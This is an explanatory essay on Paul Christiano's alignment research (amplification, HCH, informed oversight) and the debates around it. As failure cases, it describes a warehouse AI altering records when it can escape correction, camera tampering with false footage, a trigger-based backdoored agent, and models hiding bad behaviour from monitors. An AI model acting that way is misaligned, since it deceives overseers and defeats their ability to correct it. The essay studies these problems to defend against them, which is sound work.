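# Learning what an unaligned AI would have known, by iterated amplification and related methods

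## The aim of keeping an AI's knowledge and discarding its intentions

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Ordinary training may produce a system that knows a great deal, including things no human knows, but uses this knowledge for ends nobody chose. Running the system would serve those ends, but discarding it would waste what it knows, so one research programme in alignment looks for a way to get the knowledge without the ends.

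Its main author is Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, later served as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now runs the Alignment Research Center. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast, Christiano described the central objective as "trying to learn what your unaligned agent would have known". The unaligned agent is the capable AI that ordinary training would have produced, pursuing ends its makers did not intend. Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it understands the operator imperfectly. He compares an unaligned system to a bad employee, a comparison made more serious by his forecast that machines will do nearly all the important thinking, as if every living person had ten such employees.

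### How training can attach knowledge to the wrong end

The leading AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by choosing a measure of error, the loss, and running gradient descent. This method calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. One step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L(w) is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. After many such steps, the network can predict text, play a game or operate a computer.

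Under that formula, two networks that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if they produce those outputs for different reasons. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as which is simpler to encode.

In the conversation with Filan, Christiano gives the example of an AI that runs a warehouse's logistics. The warehouse occasionally sends a record of how well deliveries went back to a data centre, where it becomes training data. A network that aims at prompt deliveries will produce good records. So will a network that aims at good records, but it will alter them once it finds a way to. Suppose the operators notice this and add the episode to the training data, marked as bad. The network could learn to leave the records alone and make the deliveries, or it could learn to alter the records only when it can stop anyone from marking that as bad. Both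 lessons fit the new data equally well and give the same loss. A network that learned the second will behave like an honest one until it can alter the records without being corrected.

Christiano also describes a route he calls radically more speculative. A network could end up with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and deliberately get a low loss so that training favours future networks that resemble it.

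In 2021 this was an argument about what training could produce, and Christiano thinks events have since borne it out. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to train agents to get as much reward as they can. It had long seemed possible in theory that such agents would undermine human control and hide that they had done so, and he wrote that public evidence from recent incidents suggests this is more than theoretical. In that September statement, he put the risk at 4% over the following year and 15% over three years. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was more like 10% than 1%. He offered the September figures as subjective beliefs with no model behind them, and the November figure is no firmer.

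In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. The argument from gradient descent is compatible with that view, since it establishes only that a low loss doesn't prove a model has good aims, not that bad aims are the usual result.

### Where checking runs out

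An AI's intentions matter much less where people can check its work. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades, and some of the proofs were checked in Lean, a language in which a small program verifies every step. Barring a bug in the checker, if Lean accepts a proof and a mathematician confirms that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is true whatever the motives of the system that proved it.

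In the talk with Filan, Christiano gives the example of someone who asks an AI to write an infrastructure bill. A person can read two competing bills in full and still not know which would do more good, and a thousand readers might not know either. Christiano splits the task into searching for a bill that scores well by some standard and predicting which bills will turn out well. More computing power is enough for the search, but the AI may know more than its judges about how the bills will turn out, and the judges then have to take its word.

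They could wait and see what the bill does. Christiano grants that hindsight helps, but he illustrates his worry about it with an AI that writes a person's email. When an email is sent, an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know far better than the user which draft will get a friendly answer. Once the answer arrives, the user can judge nearly as well as the AI. After three years, the user can look back and ask what all those emails did for the friendship. But the longer the user waits, the more opportunity the AI has had to influence the impressions by which the user will judge it.

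Christiano himself says it is very unclear how soon any of this will become pressing. AI might transform the economy while people can still evaluate most of what it does.

### What the unaligned agent would have known

In most of this research, the unaligned agent is a hypothetical benchmark that nobody builds. With a given amount of data and computing power, ordinary training would have produced an agent that knew certain things, and a safe method has to learn the same things. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes a routine that uses such a benchmark. He proposes a safer algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it either produces a system that deceives its makers and resists correction, or falls too far behind the benchmark to be useful. He rules the proposal out if he can tell even one such story.

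Christiano often uses an AI with cameras as a benchmark. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI then searches for plans whose videos would rate highly. If the first model understands the world better than the raters do, the search can turn up a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show false footage that the raters would like. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the research problem of how to get such a model to report facts that it "knows" but the cameras do not show.

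The camera example also shows why the objective refers to what the agent would have known and not to what it would have done. Imitating the agent's behaviour would reproduce the tampering. But to plan the tampering, the system must somehow have represented that the camera images would not match reality, which is the fact the raters lacked. Christiano calls getting this knowledge without the plan "decoupling". He would like to change gradient descent so that it finds the knowledge alone instead of an agent that contains it. He hopes the knowledge takes up less space than a scheming agent that contains it, but he told Filan that it is very unclear whether this can work.

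The example he gave of a successful decoupling is a toy. An AI reasons in explicit statements, in a language its makers can read, and its work has four stages:

1. It converts what it observes into statements of fact, by some process that may itself be opaque.
2. It adds facts that gradient descent has stored in its weights.
3. It applies rules of inference, also learned, to derive new facts from old ones, again and again.
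4. It looks for an action of which it has derived that the action leads to someone or something pressing its reward button, and it takes that action.

Everything useful happens in the first three stages. The unwanted goal is in the fourth, and is only a choice of which sentence to look for. The decoupled version keeps the first three stages unchanged and replaces the fourth with a translator, which puts the derived facts into ordinary language and answers questions about them. People can then ask what would follow from each possible action and choose one whose consequences they like.

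The original system and the decoupled version derive the same facts about each action. The original system picks an action that it predicts will lead to the button being pressed. In the decoupled version, people read the facts and pick the action whose outcome they judge best. For example, an action might lock the operators out of the building and leave the button unguarded. The original system derives the fact that the operators will be outside but does not use it, because its last stage checks only whether the button is pressed. In the decoupled version, people learn this fact as soon as somebody asks what will happen to the operators.

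To train the decoupled version, Christiano would still use gradient descent, but would instead reward answers that people consider accurate and useful. People may be unable to judge the accuracy of a conclusion far removed from what they already know, so he would have them follow its derivation. They can assess a fact that the system proposes at step n much more easily if they can see the facts available after n − 1 steps. Amplification, a training loop in which copies of the AI help a person with questions the person could not answer alone, is one way to organise this work. Carrying out the resulting advice by hand would be slow, so people's judgements would supply the reward for training another AI, which would act.

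Christiano acknowledges that no real network works like this. He defends the simplification in *My research methodology* by arguing that capable networks will probably do something like deduction or physics simulation somewhere in their workings, and that a technique that fails on a simple reasoner is unlikely to succeed on a complicated one. He concedes that a technique could also work on the simple reasoner and fail on the complicated one, in which case he would start again with the complicated one.

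The toy example also makes the problem easier because its facts are in a language people know. A system that modelled the world as atoms bouncing around might contain no statement about human welfare to translate. Christiano spent most of his time in 2021 on this difficulty.

### Beliefs and intentions in a neural network

The toy example keeps its beliefs in one place and its goal in another. Filan objected that a neural network is just a bunch of numbers, with no apparent division of this kind. The division goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who held roughly that desires move people to act and beliefs only indicate how to satisfy those desires. A network that training has selected for good results need not be separable into beliefs and desires.

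Christiano agreed that the language is shorthand. He expects a fragmented system, with many parts that one could read as beliefs about something and many that one could read as pursuing something, and he suspects that human minds are like that too. He would be happy with a system that had no intentions, but he requires only that it not be working toward disaster, which is less than the Humean picture offers. He keeps the vocabulary because the disasters he has in mind do not happen by accident. A robot army that moved at random would not kill everyone. Something has to keep such a specific sequence of actions on course, and he calls that "intention".

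To make this more exact he defines optimisation relative to an observer. Take a computer that outputs a single bit, B. The observer does not know whether the output will be 0 or 1, and also does not know which of the two values, call it D, would lead to human extinction. For this observer the bit is optimised for extinction if news of the output makes that same output look more dangerous:

P(D = 1 | B = 1) > P(D = 1)

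Similarly, a weak chess player watching a master cannot predict the next move but still expects it to be good. Since the definition depends on what the observer knows, two people can disagree about what a system is optimising for, and Christiano accepts that in a sense both can be right. The observer who matters to him is the algorithm's designer, who has to decide what to build based on what they know at the time.

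He treats beliefs the same way. A system has a correct belief to the extent that something inside it correlates with the facts, and it has an intention to the extent that its choice of action correlates with its representation of the consequences. On this account, decoupling keeps the link from the world to the system's representations and replaces the link from those representations to its actions.

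Filan raised the case of a designer who is already certain of catastrophe. This designer learns nothing from the output, so the correlation vanishes and, by the definition, the system is not optimising for catastrophe. Christiano replied that the designer would still not know how the catastrophe would come about. If an AI sends packets of data over the internet, the designer may be sure that it will cause a disaster without knowing which packets it will send or which ones are harmful. Learning that the AI is sending a particular packet still makes that packet look more dangerous, so the definition applies. That seems a good answer, though Christiano admitted that the account has plenty of rough edges. The account also gives no method for separating knowledge from intentions. In the toy example it is easy to see where to separate them, but in a network the same weights may carry both links,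 and some researchers doubt that capability and intention can be separated at all.

### Why the safe system has to keep up

Christiano told Filan that he is "really terrified of" a situation in which an algorithm's outputs are especially likely to be valuable and also especially likely to be catastrophic, and its user understands neither why they are valuable nor why they are dangerous. A designer who knew which outputs led to disaster could block them, but in this situation nobody knows. A company that uses the outputs does better, with some probability of catastrophe every year. If it declines, the profit goes to competitors, and the people willing to accept the risk end up directing everyone else.

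Christiano therefore requires an aligned system to be competitive, meaning about as capable and about as cheap as the unaligned one it replaces. He had stated the goal earlier in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a post that offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The goal was to find, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. At that stage he was trying to match only reinforcement learning and the kind of planning done by the game-playing program AlphaZero, because he thought these were the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term and especially hard to align.

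*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness concerns the cost of producing the system, and whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness concerns whether the resulting system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger adds that doing nothing is quite safe but unacceptable, since it leaves the world where it would have been by default. The size of any shortfall in competitiveness also matters. Christiano remarks in *My research methodology* that a safe method might cost 1.01 times as much as the unsafe one or 101 times as much, and that the only way to find out is to measure it.

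Competitiveness also rules out simply not using knowledge that nobody can check. The same essay considers a learned model of the world that makes economically useful predictions about events off camera and has no close substitute. Developers fall behind if they distrust the model and set it aside, but if they trust it, they may approve a plan that depends on something off camera. Decoupling is meant to avoid that choice by giving the off-camera facts to the people who decide.

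Some researchers think this asks too much. As Christiano described their view to Filan, it is acceptable for aligned systems to be a little slower or a little dumber, because people do not want to destroy the world and will hold off on deploying the alternative. He associated this view with people who are more optimistic than he is about existing techniques. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is far more pessimistic, also gives competitiveness less weight. Researchers there would go to huge expense to get a single task done safely, then hope to use the result to make the world secure.

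The disagreement with the optimists is mostly about how people will behave. If the safe system costs one per cent more, ordinary prudence or a modest regulation might be enough, but if it costs a hundred times more, restraint would have to be nearly universal and last for years. Christiano's doubts about restraint come partly from the Covid-19 pandemic. He placed the collective response at about the 25th percentile of his expectations, and concluded that one should stop assuming that people will "just" take the obvious step. The pandemic is only one case, and an imperfect parallel, because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI, and they might find it easier to hold back than whole populations found it to change their habits.

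Christiano now asks for some restraint. In September 2026 he listed slowing development when necessary among the steps AI companies can take on their own, and wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination. In November he argued to Patel that the companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. If they slowed down together, a method that fell somewhat short of the unaligned benchmark could be good enough for a while, which is close to what the optimists said in 2021. But his reason for putting security first is still competition. If China could steal a company's models, the company could no longer slow down, even if it saw the models going wrong.

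## How amplification and distillation work

Iterated amplification was at the centre of Christiano's research in 2018. A person who cannot judge an AI's answers alone may be able to judge them with the AI's help. In amplification, a person H answers a question by consulting several copies of the current model X. This composite system is called Amplify(H, X). It takes more time and computation than asking X directly, but the answer should be better. Distillation then trains X to give the composite system's answer straight away. H can answer harder questions with the improved X, and the two steps repeat.

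### One question through two rounds

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the loop for a model that answers questions:

1. The trainers draw a question from a broad collection.
2. H asks a subquestion that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H does this several times, choosing each subquestion in light of the answers so far.
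3. H uses the subanswers to answer the original question.
4. Gradient descent adjusts X so that it gives H's final answer when it sees only the original question.
5. The loop starts again with the adjusted X.

One of the paper's tasks can be pictured as a row of 64 lockers. Each locker holds a slip with a locker number on it, and no number appears twice. The slip in locker 1 says 4, the slip in locker 4 says 7, the slip in locker 7 says 2, and the slip in locker 2 says 5. The task is to find which locker someone reaches by starting at locker 1 and following the slips four times. H can open only one locker at a time, while X reads all 64 slips at once but at first can't use them to find the answer.

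In the first round, X answers at random. If H asks X where two steps from locker 1 lead, the reply is useless, so H cannot answer the four-step question. But the collection also contains two-step questions, which H can answer without X by opening two lockers. X trains on these answers and learns to take two steps from any locker.

In the second round, H returns to the four-step question and again asks X where two steps from locker 1 lead. This time X answers 7. H asks where two steps from locker 7 lead, X answers 5, and H gives 5 as the final answer. X trains on this and many similar answers until it can take four steps without splitting the question. Each further round roughly doubles the number of steps X can take, and five rounds are enough for every question up to 63 steps.

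To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines their answers. That network produced the training data for X. H still had to supply new examples throughout training, because X's answers to the subquestions changed as X improved.

The finished model answers in one pass and no longer splits questions, perhaps using a method quite unlike H's. Running it takes about as much compute as running any other network of its size, which helps it stay competitive. But nobody can follow the steps behind its answers the way H could while working with the copies.

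### A person's judgment in place of a reward

A computer can check the answer to the locker question, but not the answer to the paper's other example, in which a city has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask copies of X how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong. Each of these questions splits further. The cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and someone has to decide how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. That is partly a value judgment, and H's decision can't be checked against any outside measure. X picks up H's way of weighing the costs by learning to reproduce H's answers, so it learns what to aim for as it becomes competent.

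The loop is meant to get an agent's knowledge without its intentions. In Christiano's warehouse example, the network could learn to alter the delivery records because its training depended on them. A model that learns from Amplify(H, X) has no such records to alter, because it trains on answers that H reached by thinking about the question with help. If the model becomes more capable than H, the extra ability comes from a great deal of this thinking, not from a search for whatever earns a high score. The hope is that enough thinking will produce what the unaligned agent would have known, though some knowledge may come only from fitting large amounts of data.

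### AlphaGo Zero and the limit of the loop

The closest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called it a proof of concept for his strategy. The program learns to predict, from a board position, which move it will choose after searching and which player will win. Guided by both predictions, it runs 1,600 steps of a search through possible continuations and plays the move that comes out best. This search serves as amplification. Training then serves as distillation by adjusting the move prediction toward the result of the search. Better predictions improve the search, which gives the predictions a new target.

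Go also has rules that decide who won. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that even a simulated game between two bad players has a winner, and that this keeps the predictions tied to reality. Amplification has no such result to check predictions against. OpenAI drew the same contrast when it announced amplification, saying that AlphaGo Zero's method strengthens an existing training signal while amplification has to build one.

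Suppose that distillation worked perfectly and the loop ran until nothing changed. X would then answer every question exactly as H would answer it with copies of X to consult, or in symbols:

X = Amplify(H, X)

Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Hubinger points out that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH is only an ideal that the training moves toward. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano described it as his best precise model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one.

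One problem is that the equation can have many solutions. A reader of Christiano's essay (2018) raised this and suspected that some would be weird. For example, if H always passed on whatever X said, any X would satisfy the equation. The loop avoids this only if every chain of subquestions ends in a question that H answers without help, as H does with the two-step locker questions.

### The inductive argument for safety

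Christiano's case that the final model would be safe resembles a mathematical proof by induction. Call a system safe if it is not working toward ends that H would reject. The argument has three premises:

1. The first model is safe.
2. If X is safe, then Amplify(H, X) is safe.
3. If Amplify(H, X) is safe, then the model distilled from it is safe.

If all three hold, every model in the series is safe, however capable it becomes.

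The first premise is the easiest to accept. In the 2018 paper, the first model answers at random and is too incompetent to scheme. More ambitious versions start with a model that imitates H at a nearly human level, which is harder to build safely.

The second premise depends on H being in charge of the composite and on the copies being well-meaning assistants. In his post on AlphaGo Zero, Christiano conceded that a search like the one used in Go would not stay aligned if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. He thought that having a system "think longer" might preserve alignment, because a system that already wants to be aligned, in some sense, could become both smarter and more aligned that way.

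The third premise has the same problem as ordinary training, because a model that matches the composite on every training question could still behave differently on other questions. One commenter on the post thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach.

Hubinger describes a partial remedy. Each time the trainers update the composite that X imitates, the composite also inspects X, using tools for examining X's internal workings and inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The inspector is always at least as capable as anything X has learned to imitate. But X might still become more capable than the composite, because it has to compress the composite's work to be useful, and deception might be easier to hide than to detect. Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception. The inspector would verify that X chooses each answer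 by how close it comes to a fixed standard, such as what HCH would say, and not by the answer's effects.

In the version above, X learns by imitating the composite. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications X would instead learn to maximise a reward supplied by the composite. That might make X more capable, but X would then be rewarded for any answer that H and the copies wrongly rate highly, so the original problem returns in a milder form.

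Even a small risk at each step of this argument compounds over many rounds. If each amplification and each distillation independently had a 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that a model was still safe after fifty rounds would be about 37%. In 2017 Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". The commenter who worried about distillation was more pessimistic, largely because of the extra time the method would need. He gave a 10% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned agent this way within five times the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 60% chance that it could do so within a hundred times.

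### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small algorithmic tasks. One was the locker task. In the other four, the model had to work out the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables, add up a function's values over all inputs that matched a pattern, find the shortest route between two points in a network, or find which group a point belonged to. The tasks began at size 8 and grew to size 64 as the model improved.

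A short program, rather than a person, played H, splitting each question by a fixed rule and combining the answers. For comparison, the researchers trained a network directly on the correct answers. The amplified model received none of these except elementary facts, such as the number on a single slip. It learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than the directly trained network. It needed about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate its own training answers.

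The most encouraging result was that the method needed so little input from H. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification queried the stand-in for H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task. Learning to split a question was far easier than learning to solve it. If this carried over to harder subjects, a modest amount of expert time could be enough to train a very capable model. The researchers thought it probably would, although they expected realistic tasks to need much more data.

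Errors built up slightly from level to level. A composite answers correctly only if several subanswers are correct, so at each level of difficulty it was slightly less accurate than X was at the level below. X was in turn less accurate than the composite it imitated. In these tasks, the losses were small enough for training to continue.

The experiments showed that the loop can be stable even though its target keeps moving and no outside reward guides it. The paper acknowledges that they did not test whether people can split the questions that matter, since the researchers picked tasks with a known way of splitting them. The experiments also did not test the inductive argument, because a program that looks up slips has no values that could get lost between one model and the next.

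### Factored cognition

The factored cognition hypothesis holds that any hard task can be broken into pieces small enough for one person to do while knowing little about the rest. The loop could make progress even if this is not fully true. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, and they have none of the rivalries that slow down human organisations. But the gains have to continue round after round, and they would stop at any problem that nobody could split. Hubinger's example is flashes of insight. If some problems require them and no tree of people can reproduce them, amplification will fall short of other methods.

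Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied the hypothesis using people instead of machine learning. Ought (2018) described two kinds of experiment. In one, participants broke questions into subquestions for others to answer. In the other, a relay, they took turns editing a shared workspace. Ought called these experiments exploratory and did not intend them as substantial evidence for or against the hypothesis. *Solving math problems by relay* reported that the groups found the problems hard, but that the cause might have been the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software.

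The most informative test came later, when Ought (2020) asked whether people could judge an argument if each saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Each step went to at least four judges, who had not seen the review or the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to hold.

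Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the longer arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and the judges disagreed widely. At another plausible setting, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. So the judges could detect some bad arguments, though not reliably.

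One mistake involved a false claim that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The whole review made it clear that they were older, since one had graduated from college, but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a reviewer can make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Ought expected larger arguments to help with such cases, but did not test this.

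In 2021 OpenAI applied the same idea to summarising books. A version of its language model GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised the summaries, until a single summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step quickly without having read the book. The book summaries were sensible, but only about 5% were as good as those written by people. The experiment showed that splitting a task can extend human feedback to material people don't have time to read. Most books can be cut into sections, but it is less clear where to divide a research problem.

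### AI-assisted oversight at the laboratories

AI companies have since adopted the idea that AI should help people supervise AI, without committing to a tree of questions. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The company expects AI to go beyond human ability, making it increasingly hard for people to supervise unaided, so it would use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems. It calls this "amplified oversight" and makes it the first step in training an aligned model. The developers would use the improved judgments to train the model and would work out which situations call for such judgments.

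The plan relies less on induction than Christiano's argument did. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets them test their methods as models improve and prepare only for the next few steps. In case those methods fail, they also plan a second line of defence, in which they treat the model as an untrusted insider, limit what it can reach and monitor what it does. They warn against using that monitoring as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The same danger applies to a variant of amplification that Hubinger describes, in which the composite's inspection of X feeds directly into X's training.

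In late 2025, Hubinger wrote in a discussion of his essay on alignment that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems. He hoped that models would eventually be able to align their successors with little human checking, but said "we are very much not there yet".

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky wrote the most detailed early critique of amplification in March 2018, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky's main objection was that safe parts do not necessarily make a safe whole. He imagined a huge bureaucracy of people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with no one seeing the whole. If they started out knowing only arithmetic and had to invent an advanced technique for training neural networks, Yudkowsky could not see how they would manage it unless they were mechanically running a program that none of them understood.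 In that case their good intentions would do nothing to control what the program did, and it could be harmful without their knowing.

Christiano agreed that aligned people can carry out an unaligned process, and said he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so he wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. This is a better argument than the one Yudkowsky attacked, but the second premise of the induction still has to be shown. Christiano attributed the disagreement to differing views on whether people can split up cognitive work, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

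Another critic later described how a tree of well-meaning copies could go wrong. Deep in the tree, one copy ignores its task and sends back a persuasive argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. Other copies pass it on because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. An enormous tree produces many such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top. Wei Dai, a researcher who was also sceptical of HCH, doubted that the failures of human organisations were evidence here, because economists explain those failures by the members' conflicting interests, and copies of one person have no conflicting interests. The critic replied that there had been plenty of coordination problems even at start-ups of about twenty people who basically shared a goal.

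Yudkowsky also argued that imitation might have to be implausibly exact. Imitating a person is attractive because a perfect copy has only the properties the person has. If an AI writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube, people can easily check that the program solves the cube. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals through the way it uses the computer's memory. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would not add such a hidden function, but an imitation that merely passes for the programmer might, because people might not notice it. Perfect imitation is also harder than doing the task better. To imitate a pocket calculator exactly, a person would need all of its abilities as well as their own. So an AI that could imitate people perfectly would probably already be more capable than people, and somebody would have to make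 it safe first.

Christiano accepted nearly all of this. He thought perfect imitation was implausible and did not plan to rely on it. He wanted a smarter overseer that had access to the model's thinking and could recognise when an action had a hidden purpose, along with methods to find the situations where a model was most likely to behave badly. His imperfect copies would make plenty of mistakes, but these would make them less competent, not malicious. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either the informed overseer or the reliability methods were impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. His plan therefore depended mostly on oversight rather than imitation, and much of his later research was on oversight.

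Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version of the scheme that trained a million different predictors and compared them to weed out dishonest ones. Christiano said that he had become pessimistic about such methods and that a millionfold overhead was unacceptable. Yudkowsky would have been interested in a method that ran twenty times slower, but Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

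Yudkowsky's remaining worry was that copies could pass too little information to one another to preserve their ability. A copy that works for one day can pass on only what it writes down, and the next copy must use part of its day to read it. He was not sure that a system of below-average people who each lived for a day would ever invent the wheel. Christiano expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and proposed running the experiment. Ought's work with film reviews offers slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Judges sometimes erred because a short quotation could not convey what was clear from the whole review. But those arguments had only a few steps, and the judges could not ask for more of the text.

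### The disagreement in 2025

The same objections came up in a 2025 discussion of whether people could hand alignment research over to AI. One researcher suggested, as an illustration, that a simulated Yudkowsky with three months to think might consult many other three-month copies and produce what a single copy would produce in six months. A critic replied that some computations have to happen in sequence, and that adding workers hardly speeds them up unless the number of workers grows exponentially. The copies could take turns, but then everything one copy had understood would have to fit into its message to the next. The designers could get around this by giving each copy a task as trivial as simulating one logic gate, but then no copy would understand the whole, and safe parts would again not guarantee a safe system.

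Ought's early experiments were not designed to settle the question, and its later one partly succeeded. The critic's further claim, that Ought had tried roughly this experiment and that it "did not work at all", is therefore too strong.

The researcher who proposed the copies soon stopped defending them. He had chosen amplification because it is simple to discuss, but he expected developers to train AI agents mostly on tasks that a computer can check instead. They would also add a final stage of training with AI-assisted oversight and examine whether the agents change their minds in response to evidence as the most reasonable people would. The critic asked why good performance on checkable tasks would carry over to judging whether the next AI is safe, which no computer can check.

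A commenter on Hubinger's essay defended the induction. He argued that an aligned model can help align a slightly smarter one, which can help align the next, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 is already the first case. He also cited an experiment in which weak supervisors with AI help successfully oversaw a stronger model. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working, but he pointed out that a misaligned model could use the same process to align its successor with itself. He also thought that the gap between successive models would grow, making each step harder than the last.

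Another commenter disputed that the margin grows. The length of task that AI systems can complete half the time has been doubling at a steady rate. Suppose a new model completes a task of a certain length half the time, and its predecessor does the same for tasks half as long. If someone splits the long task into two equal parts, the predecessor will complete both a quarter of the time. With such a split, the older model stays about the same distance behind, however long the tasks become. Hubinger replied that the task in question is overseeing a system smarter than the overseer, and he was not sure that anyone could split it that way.

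## Overseers that know everything the model knows

Amplification should keep the overseer more capable than the model it trains, but a more capable overseer can still lack a fact that the model has. Suppose a publisher trains a model to write original stories, and an editor scores each one. The model copies a chapter from an obscure novel and knows that it did. The editor may know far more about literature and still give the chapter a high score, because finding the source would mean searching an enormous number of books. Christiano calls the task of giving the overseer the model's knowledge informed oversight, and his plan for amplification depends on it.

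Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a short formal version. An overseer B cares about some quantity U and supervises a weaker agent A. For each action y, A receives the reward B(y), which is B's estimate of U(y). If A cannot predict in which direction B's estimates are wrong, the action with the highest expected reward is also, as far as A can tell, the action with the highest U. If A can predict the errors, it gets the most reward by finding actions that B overrates.

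The stakes are higher when the agent defends a computer network and can earn its owner's approval by disabling the alarms. The owner can watch every bit the agent sends and still learn almost nothing, because the owner can't tell what the bits will do without the agent's knowledge of the network.

One reader asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it didn't understand. He answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a model barred from taking them would not be competitive. The rule is also hard to apply, since almost any action has some consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't.

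The reader also suggested that the agent could explain itself. But the explanation might be in bad faith, as Shah and colleagues also warn. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges made more mistakes than in debate, where two AI models argue for opposing answers. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Even a sincere explanation could fall short, because a model may know something from complicated patterns across its whole training set that a hint can't convey.

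### From the agent's choice to the designers' expectations

If the overseer did know everything the agent knew, its rewards would be safe to maximise. Let U(a) be how good an action a really is, and let the reward for a be the overseer's expectation of U(a). Assume that training has worked, so that the agent picks whichever action has the higher reward. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent chose a1 over a2.
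2. So a1 has the higher reward.
3. The reward is the overseer's expectation of U, so the overseer expects a1 to be better than a2.
4. The designers trust the overseer's expectations over the agent's and over their own, whatever they learn about what the agent believes.
5. So the designers should also expect a1 to be better than a2.

The difficulty is all in the fourth step. Suppose the overseer gives one security plan 7 points and another 6, and the agent picks the first. If the designers then learn that the agent knows of a hole in the first plan, they should stop trusting the 7, unless the overseer also knew about the hole, in which case the score already reflects it. In terms of Christiano's definition of optimisation, if the overseer were fully informed, nothing the designers learned about the agent's beliefs could make its choice look more dangerous.

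The argument covers only what the agent knows while the overseer is scoring it. An agent might have learned to behave well until someone factors a certain 617-digit number, without believing now that it will ever misbehave. An overseer that shared all its beliefs would find nothing wrong. To catch such an agent, Christiano would also train an adversary to look for descriptions of situations in which the agent would behave unacceptably.

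### What a computation believes

The fourth step needs a definition of what it means for one system to know everything that another knows. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) proposes a definition of this property, which Christiano called "ascription universality", partly to save better names for the better definitions he hoped would follow.

Christiano begins with the overseer, A, a system that answers questions in some fixed language such as English. People find out what A believes by asking it. If they ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes and A answers "probably", they ascribe to A the belief that there probably are. Christiano accepts this test for A because an overseer is useful only if people can get its knowledge by asking. It would be a poor test of belief in general, since it fails for anyone who lies or who speaks only Spanish.

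The model under supervision may be hiding what it knows, so asking is not enough there. Christiano considers any computation C and lists several ways to ascribe beliefs to it:

- An observer can treat C as pursuing a goal and work out which beliefs would make its behaviour sensible. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it expects Black to win a certain line of play.
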